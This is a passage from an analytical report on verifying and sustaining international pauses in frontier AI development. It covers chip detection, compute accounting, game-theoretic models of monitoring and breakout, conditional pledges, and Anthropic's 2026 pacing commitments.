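| 10,000 | about a day | good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | much lower |
| 100 | 4 months | very poor by physical means |

Passing the limit would be a breach but probably not a catastrophe, since some models had passed it by 2025. The larger worry is deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden government site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than this open study did, but outsiders don't know how small.

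The Scher draft's threshold for declaring a cluster is 16 H100s, over 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably reveal. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accordingly treats satellite images as one method among several. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because scattered data centres are becoming better at working together as one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's concern that many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power, and that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who is using it.

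### Training records

At a declared data centre, inspectors still have to find out what the chips have been doing. In one approach, compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of all the work its chips have done, and inspectors re-run a sample to check it. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. The re-runs require computers that both sides trust with secret code, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be hard to provide. They think most verification methods need years of development, though inspectors with physical access to the chips could often do without those methods.

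Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They rated rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable at the time, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed hard conditions, with rapid progress in algorithms and training that runs across many small sites. They expect that governments could install devices outside the chips, for example in networking equipment, after perhaps several months of focused work, but that new features inside the chips would take several years to spread.

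*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on projects that use thousands of chips for months. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. States could probably get around these until more research makes them secure. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Governments could start these much sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state determined to hide something.

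Engineers have begun to develop some of the missing tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record the traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world, as raw evidence of what the chips did, but it does not address undeclared chips. Governments are at an early stage too. In 2026 the think tank IFP was still recommending that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

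### Research that needs few chips

Research is harder to check than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible mechanisms, from code reviews to sting operations, but is uncertain how well countries could verify a ban. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the size at which the draft treaty requires a cluster to be declared, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

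Some features of research make it easier to police. Inspectors are more likely to notice a project when it moves from small experiments to the large ones that confirm a method works. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. A secret project needs some of them, and any of them might talk. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective checks on secret projects. Scher cites the American securities regulator as a model. It gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

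A ban would also discourage people from doing frontier research. Scher guesses that the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. However, if AI systems can do most of the research by the time an agreement begins, a secret project will need chips but very few people, and so will have fewer potential whistleblowers.

### How much monitoring is enough

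Inspectors would therefore probably find a large project but miss a small one. An agreement can survive some uncertainty, because a member may stay even if it has a fair chance of getting away with a breakout. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the November 2026 paper whose simulated pauses appeared earlier, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much monitoring an agreement needs.

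In Gan's game, a leader and a follower have both stopped improving their AI. At a review date, each decides whether to continue the pause or advance in secret. Four payoffs describe what a country can get:

| Payoff | What happens | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* | Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| *T* | It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
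| *R* | Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| *S* | It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over the outcome is worth 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 percent if neither develops, 80 percent if one does and 60 percent if both do. Developing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country does better by developing, whether the other pauses or develops, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both would race without monitoring.

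Monitoring at intensity *m* detects a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that a breakout escapes notice throughout a response window of *w* months is then *e*⁻ᵐʷ, where *e* is about 2.72. If the other country notices in time, it resumes development, and the country that broke out gets *R* instead of *T*. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if

*C* ≥ *e*⁻ᵐʷ × *T* + (1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ) × *R*.

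Subtracting *R* from both sides leaves

*C* − *R* ≥ *e*⁻ᵐʷ × (*T* − *R*),

and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, the countries need an average of 0.032 findings a month, so a breakout would last 31 months on average before anyone noticed. The chance of noticing it within the window is only 32 percent. That is enough because, compared with cooperation, a country gains 0.7 from an undetected breakout but loses 1.5 from a detected one.

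Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Each country pays 27 for each unit of *m*, and it will join only if *C* − 27*m* is at least *R*. The most that either will pay for is therefore

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / 27 = 0.056 findings a month.

The two limits meet where 0.383/*w* equals 0.056, at a window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterrence requires more monitoring than the benefits of cooperation justify, and both countries would rather race.

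The prospect of discovery deters a breach only if the other country would respond. In this example it would, because it gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. If a race were so dangerous that the country did better by waiting, its threat to resume development would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout.

Deterring a breakout is also much easier than making one fail. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent with a 12-month window would take six times as much monitoring. This would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, while cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Even if the countries gave up the whole 1.5 for monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 51 percent of the time. The agreement therefore protects each country against a rival that weighs whether a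 breakout is worth the risk, but much less against one that is reckless or values winning more highly than the others think.

### Why the window shrinks while everyone complies

A pause stops research, but countries can keep building data centres to serve customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower breaking out in month 24 would have sixteen times as much as at the start. Because of diminishing returns, its own research would be only four times as fast. The leader is still where it was when the pause began, so the follower has the same distance to cover. Its catch-up time, which Gan uses as the window for responding to the breakout, falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. The fall is less than three-quarters because the follower also progresses by copying the leader, and in the model extra computing power doesn't speed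 up copying.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window shrinks to 6.89 months. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the capability gap has not changed since the first day. If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and restraint can be sustained through month 31.8. After that, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for the follower to catch up, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months, which they never have.

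The time available to detect a breach shrinks even if the payoffs stay the same, so an inspection system that is good enough in the first month may be inadequate a year later. Detecting a breakout ten months after it began would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began in month 12.

The last supportable date depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If it stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, but its cap of fourfold growth a year allows computing power to double every six months. If growth reached that cap, the cap would do little to slow the shrinking of the window.

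Members can also extend restraint by making cooperation more valuable. Gan considers a rule under which the follower does as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In the example, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises *C* from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes a breakout less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. A window of 5.44 months is then enough, and members can sustain restraint through month 25.5.

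### Rivals of nearly equal strength

The follower in the main example is six months behind the leader, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying. It has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs a full year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down in the same way. The table shows how the result changes when the rivals are more alike, or would get unequal shares of control in a race.

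| Situation | Window at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Copying supplies 41 percent of the follower's progress | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal computing power | 4.4 | never |
| Equal rivals, where a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, where an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |
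| Leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 12.0 | 10.8 |

Between equals, any secret advance immediately puts one side ahead. If any lead were decisive, there would be no time to respond and monitoring could not help. Gan therefore asks how long a lead must be before the other side cannot recover. Restraint can start only if that lead is at least 6.89 months.

Monitoring costs matter even more between close rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement between such rivals never starts at the original price of monitoring, but it can start at half that price, because a window of 3.45 months is then enough.

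The main example may be too optimistic about the United States and China. It assumes the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow, but Parrack estimates that China has about 11 percent of America's AI computing power. If China uses it as productively as the model assumes, Gan's results put the last supportable date between month 2.5 and month 8. The date could be later if Chinese developers get less research out of each chip, or if monitoring is cheaper than the example assumes.

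### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and no evidence shows how much a government values control compared with survival. The monitoring cost of 27 is also an assumption. The months are therefore not forecasts, though the window shrinks under every set of assumptions in the table above. The window also depends heavily on how dangerous a race is. With the risks from the main simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would at first rather wait than answer a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to resume becomes credible after 6.1 months. Restraint can then be supported only until month 10.4.

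The model includes only two countries and treats each review as a single decision. Once a country breaks out it cannot stop, and if the other responds too late, neither has another chance. These simplifications could make restraint look harder or easier than it is. Repeated reviews might strengthen cooperation, because members would have more to lose from cheating, but more members would mean more potential breakouts to watch for. The assumption that a late response is useless may also be too strong. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out overtakes a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage.

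Gan also keeps the price of monitoring constant, although satellite evidence suggests it will rise. As algorithms improve, a dangerous project needs fewer chips, so inspectors have to find smaller sites to keep the same chance of discovery. In the model, the countries could afford a unit cost of at most about 34 by month 12, so the agreement would already have ended if the price had risen by more than a quarter.

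### Why an easy exit can help

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that making it as hard as possible for members to leave an agreement can backfire. The paper studies a proposed device that would sit beside each AI chip and prove what the chip had done. Members could use it only to verify compliance, or they could also have it block forbidden work. If they used it only for verification, any member could leave at once, but the others could do the same when they discovered a breach, so the first to leave would gain only a small head start.

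If the devices also blocked forbidden work, a member couldn't leave so easily. But a member that had secretly found a way around the block would have an advantage over those whose chips were still blocked, and its lead would grow while they worked to free their own chips. A rule that holds back honest members longer than the cheater can therefore make cheating more attractive.

Aarne and Petrie express the argument as a condition. Continued cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *q*, and the first side to leave otherwise wins with probability *p*, neither wants to leave as long as

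*W* × (1 − *q*) × *p* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *q* at 10 percent, the agreement is stable if the first party to leave has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. Between otherwise equal rivals, quick detection and an immediate response would keep that chance close to 50 percent. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit falls to 56 percent, so even a modest head start could break the agreement. At a 50 percent chance of winning, the agreement is stable only if *W* is below about 2.2.

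This condition treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe that harms everyone. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat, which makes leaving more tempting than their formula suggests. They also make an exception to the case for an easy exit. If a brief, large-scale violation could bring a decisive victory or cause a disaster, blocking the forbidden work would be safer than detecting it. They think that with nearly immediate verification, this exception would apply only if a breakout could succeed within hours, which they considered implausible in April 2025. Secret chips would weaken the argument, because the devices cannot report on chips that don't have them.

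An easy exit also makes any failure of the agreement more dangerous. If an agreement based on verification collapses, all its members have large amounts of computing power that they can immediately turn to dangerous work, and the race that follows may be faster than the one they stopped. That prospect may discourage them from leaving. Plan A's rule that new chips must be destructible would reduce the danger, and mutual kill switches would also let each side answer a breakout without first restarting its own research.

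In Gan's model, each month that the injured country needs to restart comes out of the response window. A one-month delay moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

### False alarms

Gan's model assumes that everyone can trust a finding. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the most direct objection to that assumption, though it addresses a different proposal. Under that proposal, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. The article argues that states can't observe progress well enough to know when to act. Chips and data centres are easier to count than new algorithms, and a better algorithm can produce a large advance on modest hardware. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1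 surprised American officials and developers in January 2025, although both had been watching China's progress. Advances may also come in bursts that end before a rival understands them.

A restraint agreement avoids some of these difficulties. Its members open their sites to inspectors, who have to establish whether forbidden work is taking place, not how close a rival is to superintelligence. But members still need to estimate how close a breakout would be to success, because that determines how long they have to respond. A secret advance in algorithms could shorten that time without anyone outside the project knowing. To be safe, members would have to plan for less time than their best estimate and pay for the extra monitoring.

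The opposite danger is mistaking innocent activity for a breach. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Under a restraint agreement, such a mistake could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Suppose that in any month there is a 0.5 percent chance that a member is breaking out, and that the monitoring system raises an alarm in 90 percent of months with a breakout and 5 percent of months without one. About one alarm in twelve would then be real, and over two years of perfect compliance there would be a 71 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

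Members would therefore need to investigate before resuming development, which would use up part of the response window. In Gan's example, two months spent checking an alarm would have the same effect as two months spent restarting, and would bring the last supportable date forward by eight months. The Scher draft's 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors would keep this delay short only after the council had agreed to call the inspection.

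## Conditional pledges to pause

Inspection can protect an agreement only after developers have joined it. To get them to join, some people have turned to conditional pledges, in which each signer promises to stop if enough others stop. These are assurance contracts, like Kickstarter pledges, and in this form provision-point thinking already has supporters in the AI debate.

Unconditional appeals have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that none could be confident the others would follow. A conditional pledge addresses that doubt by binding each laboratory only if the others also commit.

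### A walkout with a trigger

A proposal from May 2026 applies the idea to AI researchers. Each would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months once N colleagues in each laboratory had made the same pledge. During that time they could take leave or do only safety research. K and N are not yet set, and researchers would first answer a survey about what conditions they could accept. The provisional list of laboratories is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would show how many people had signed at each laboratory, without naming it, so that signers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect. The proposal is modelled on a voluntary moratorium by synthetic biologists on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

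This scheme is probably closer to the footbridge example than any other scheme for restraint in AI. The contribution has a fixed size, so a researcher who returns after K months has contributed everything they pledged. Everyone knows what triggers the walkout. The walkout is also supposed to win the attention of governments and the public, and that attention could last after the researchers return.

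The trigger is hard to meet, though, because it fails if any one laboratory falls short of N. If each of the seven had an 80 percent chance of reaching N, independently of the rest, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only 21 percent. Leaving out the two Chinese laboratories would raise that to 33 percent, but researchers elsewhere might then refuse to walk out while Chinese work continued. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the less safety-minded laboratories were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need their researchers too.

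Signers also can't be sure they would lose only K months of pay. Researchers who stop work against their managers' wishes could lose their jobs, and foreigners on American work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. The proposal lets people revoke a pledge when their circumstances change, so the number of pledges could fall just as it neared the trigger.

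A walkout also withholds labor that laboratories need less each month. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. People still chose the research directions, and losing them would set the company back. But a value of N that would have stopped a laboratory in 2024 might only slow it in 2027.

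### Anthropic's conditions

The same document contains an unusually explicit conditional offer from an AI company. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that they think it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They expect that, if there were systems for checking that developers elsewhere had really stopped, Anthropic would slow down or pause provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

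They think a pause would be worth having only if several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms and each could verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. One laboratory could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change which laboratory is in front.

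This offer lacks most of the terms of an assurance contract. It specifies neither a number of laboratories nor a date, and it calls for a defined trigger without proposing one. With "we expect that we would," Anthropic predicts its conduct but does not commit to pausing if the conditions are met. The verification condition also cannot be met yet, even if rivals are willing, because the inspection tools need years of development. Anthropic did promise unconditionally to do research on such tools.

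In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement sets no trigger for a pause, and no signer commits to stopping anything.

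Such a statement can still change what people expect of one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that people know something and know that the others know it too. This matters in an assurance game, since each side holds back only if it expects the other to. But signing a request requires little of the signer, and it doesn't show whether they would give up a month's work, let alone a lead over competitors.

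### Offers and acts in the autumn of 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two depend on what others do. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training.

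On 30 November Amodei announced further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to alignment and related projects. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend it if it is unhappy with its progress by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which Amodei called an experiment.

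The table separates what Anthropic offered from what it did.

| Commitment in 2026 | Depends on others? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably do (June) | Yes | No trigger defined |
| Admit outside evaluators (September) | No | Begun |
| Common limits on pace among companies in democracies (September) | Yes | Proposed |
| Delay the next pretraining run (November) | No | Under way |
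| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research (November) | No | Announced |
| A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies (November) | Yes | Proposed |

OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Its leaders propose limits that the laboratories would agree on together, so their offer is conditional.

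The acts are real but small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of their effect. The six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

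Pledges to pause AI development are harder to compare than tokens given to a footbridge fund, which all have the same value. Six weeks of one kind of abstention is worth two or three days of progress, so rivals would have to agree on how to measure the restraint before deciding whether to match it.

The autumn also gave reasons to doubt how long a conditional offer stays open. In a November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This does not strictly contradict the June document, because that offer depended on verification that nobody can yet provide, but a rival would be unwise to plan around it. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the Future of Life Institute accuses the company of an earlier retreat, in which it abandoned promises to pause unsafe development when it revised its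 safety policy that year. This is an opponent's account, written for a campaign, but it points to a weakness of every promise a company makes to itself, which is that the company can rewrite it.

Anthropic's shares, which it had listed on 19 November, rose when it announced the delay, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading after a modest delay can't show what a long halt would cost.

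### What the trigger buys

An assurance contract addresses the fear of being the first to abstain. To see how much this helps, suppose two developers have the payoffs used earlier: each gets 3 a month from joint restraint, 0 from a joint race, and −2 from abstaining alone. Suppose also that racing while the other abstains brings only 1, which makes this an assurance game.

Without a contract, each developer has to guess what the other will do. A developer that signs the contract gets 3 if the other also signs. If the other doesn't sign, both keep racing and the signer gets 0.

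| Chance that the other is willing | Abstain without a contract | Race without a contract | Sign a conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 75 percent | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

Without the contract, a developer needs to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back before restraint is worth trying. With it, signing is worthwhile if there is any chance that the rival will sign, because refusing would leave both developers racing for a payoff of 0. Each developer also learns from the signatures that the other is willing to sign, which it could not learn otherwise.

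Now suppose a breakout is worth 10 a month, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. The case for signing is at least as strong as before, since the trigger would stop the rival and let the signer break out unopposed. Once both have signed, whether they keep abstaining still depends on the earlier monthly condition, with the same patience and response time, because the contract doesn't change it. Kickstarter avoids this gap by charging the backer's card when the project reaches its goal, so the pledge is fulfilled as soon as it takes effect. A developer that signs still has to abstain every month.

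The refund also fails once the trigger is reached. Before then, a conditional pledge works as well as any refund, because a signer has given up nothing. Afterwards, the nearest equivalent is a right to resume if others break the agreement, which lets a developer return to its former speed but doesn't restore its position. For example, a leader might be six months ahead of a follower that moves at half the leader's former pace when it has nothing to copy. If the leader stops for three months while the follower secretly continues, the leader resumes with a lead of 4.5 months. If the follower can manage four-fifths of the leader's former pace, the lead falls to 3.6 months.

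### Paying the signers when the trigger is missed

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract of 1998, in which an organiser pays the signers if too few people sign, strengthens the first stage further.

An organiser might be able to afford this for the researchers' walkout. Suppose N is 100 at each of the seven laboratories and the organiser promises each signer $1,000 if the trigger is missed. The organiser would owe $699,000 if the pledge fell one signature short, and nothing if it succeeded. The payment would have to compensate signers for the drawbacks of signing, such as the risk that an employer finds out, and $1,000 may be far too little.

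The money would give researchers a strong reason to sign even if they think the trigger has no chance of being met, or don't intend to leave if it is. Small compensation had a similar effect in An and colleagues' model. A false signature is worse than a missing one here, because it could set off a walkout that fewer people join than pledged to.

Developers tempted to break the pause would be just as keen to sign. They would collect Tabarrok's payment if the agreement failed to start, and gain a head start by resuming development if it took effect. The payment offers no incentive after the agreement starts, which is when developers need one to keep pausing.

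A deposit would work in the opposite direction. Each developer would pay it on joining and lose it if the others caught it breaking out. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a breakout worth 10 a month, staying in the agreement is worth 60 in all, while breaking out is worth 92 if the others need twelve months to respond. Because the developer would not lose the deposit until a year later, the deposit has to be worth 59 to close that gap of 32. That is nearly twenty months of the benefits of joint restraint. A deposit of 22 would be enough if the others could respond in nine months, and less than 1 would be enough if they could respond in seven.

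A deposit of that kind still discourages breaches after the pledges take effect, but it has limits. Somebody has to hold the money where a powerful state can't seize it back. A developer that expects superintelligence to bring it everything else would not care about losing the deposit. The deposit also deters only breaches that the others discover, so it makes good inspection easier to rely on but doesn't replace it.

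### Signing again every month

If restraint is a monthly contribution, the pledge could be monthly too. Each developer would promise to abstain in June if every other developer had complied in May and had also signed for June. This would turn an open-ended commitment into a series of short ones, each with its own conditions.

A renewable pledge handles open departures well because a member that declines to renew releases the others the same day, so nobody is left abstaining alone. The response time in the monthly condition is therefore zero, and a member that leaves openly gains nothing over a joint race. The pledge is also easier to make, because a government that would never commit for ten years may commit for thirty days.

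A member that has secretly begun a project will still sign every month, because its signature keeps the others paused. Monthly renewal therefore speeds up the response to a secret breach only if each round brings new evidence, for example if members must submit their chip registers before signing.

Frequent renewal also gives an agreement more chances to fail. If each round has a 98 percent chance of succeeding, an agreement renewed monthly has a 62 percent chance of surviving the 24 rounds in two years. An agreement renewed quarterly goes through only eight rounds in that time and has an 85 percent chance.

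Requiring every signature also creates a bargaining problem, because each member can threaten each month to withhold its own. In a group of five where joint restraint is worth 3 a month to each member, the other four would together pay up to 12 a month for the fifth member's signature. A sensible compromise would be a pledge that continues unless a member gives notice. Members could still leave openly, but a late signature or a change of government would not end the agreement by accident.

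### Acts that need doing only once

Some of the work that makes restraint possible resembles building a bridge, in that it is done once and the result lasts. The clearest case is declaring existing chips, because a state cannot take back their locations once it has disclosed them. The first state to declare shows its rivals what to spy on or attack, so each state has reason to wait. A conditional pledge suits this problem because it can require that either all states declare on the same day or none does.

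Installing monitoring equipment is similar, because it is a job that can be completed and that outsiders can count site by site. The owner can remove the equipment later, but doing so would warn the others. Developing the inspection tools needs a joint trigger only for the money, since one working design can serve everybody. Ordinary fundraising with a refund would suit it well.

A more ambitious proposal would turn much of the restraint itself into a one-time act. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes a report by a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. Under their plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Over time, chips that only run approved models would replace most or all of the existing stock. Even if stolen, the new chips would be of little practical use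 for training a frontier model.

The group assumes that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing, or that the others would detect a defection in reasonable time. This assumption makes the situation close to an assurance game, where a conditional pledge is most useful. The plan would also slow any breakout, since a government would first need new training chips. A rival would need them too in order to respond, so the old trade-off between removing the temptation to defect and keeping the means of retaliation applies.

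| Act | What it leaves in place | What must continue |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring existing chips | Knowledge of where they are | Reports of new chips and transfers |
| Installing monitors | Equipment at known sites | Reading the data and investigating alarms |
| Developing inspection tools | Designs that anyone can use | Updates as evasion improves |
| Replacing training chips | A stock of little use for frontier training | Control of the chip factories |
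| Delaying one training run | Very little after the run begins | Everything |

The last row is there for contrast. A delay is easy to announce and to count, and it is still a monthly contribution.

The first three acts could come before any decision to pause. States that have declared their chips and accepted monitors are better placed to sustain restraint later, and a refusal to do even this gives other states useful information. Some safeguards would be prudent, since an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

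### Waiting for the others, or stopping first

In the autumn of 2026 a dispute broke out over whether a company should wait for a joint pause. Scott Alexander, the Astral Codex Ten writer who worked on Plan A, opened it with the essay *Against SURA*, short for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". As Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the essay opposes the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously must stop whether or not the race goes on without them, and with no plan for what happens if it does.

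Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The objection to stopping alone is that, if neither pause happens, a careful company that has already stopped can't reach powerful AI before careless ones do. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that a global pause probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come from careful companies getting there first.

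In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that this objection defeats only the weakest version of the idea. In his version, a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if the pause does not lead others to pause. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and can adapt the definition as others join.

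Irving also disputes that a conditional pause is easier to ask for. A company that promises to stop if others stop must act on evidence about its rivals that is ambiguous and depends on guesses about their strategy. Irving argues that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

Anthropic's delay shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. A competitor could have promised in October to slow down if another frontier company did. It would then have had two measures of Anthropic's slowdown, six weeks by the calendar and two or three days by Lifland's model. It could have defended either one, and would have had a commercial reason to prefer the second.

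The more rivals a developer has, the less sure it can be that all of them have stopped. In the assurance game above, a developer without a contract holds back only if it is at least 50 percent sure that the others are doing the same. Suppose that one racer is enough to lose the good, and that the developer is 80 percent sure of each rival separately. With three rivals, the chance that all have stopped is 51 percent. With four, it is 41 percent, so the developer would race even though it thinks each rival has probably stopped.

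But Irving's version has the same difficulty, because the company must eventually judge whether the others have followed. If the evidence is unclear, a promise to stop if others stop leaves everybody racing, while a pause that ends if others fail to follow leaves one company paused until it decides otherwise. Letting the company define the pause internally also creates a problem, since rivals may not know what they would have to do to match it. A review date and a published test for what counts as following would help with both problems.

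Using the earlier figures, a company that stops first also loses 2 for each month it abstains alone, or 5.7 over three months after discounting. Lasting joint restraint that starts in the fourth month is worth 51, so a three-month trial pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of joint restraint by at least about 11 percentage points. If the leader also gives up part of its lead, and values that part at 10, the pause has to raise the chance by at least about 31 points. The main disagreement is over whether a pause by one company could do that, and nobody has tried one long enough to tell.

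Lifland and the AI Futures Project recommend a pause similar to Irving's for the United States as a whole. The country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The same group is behind Plan A, so supporting a coordinated pause does not commit anyone to waiting for one.

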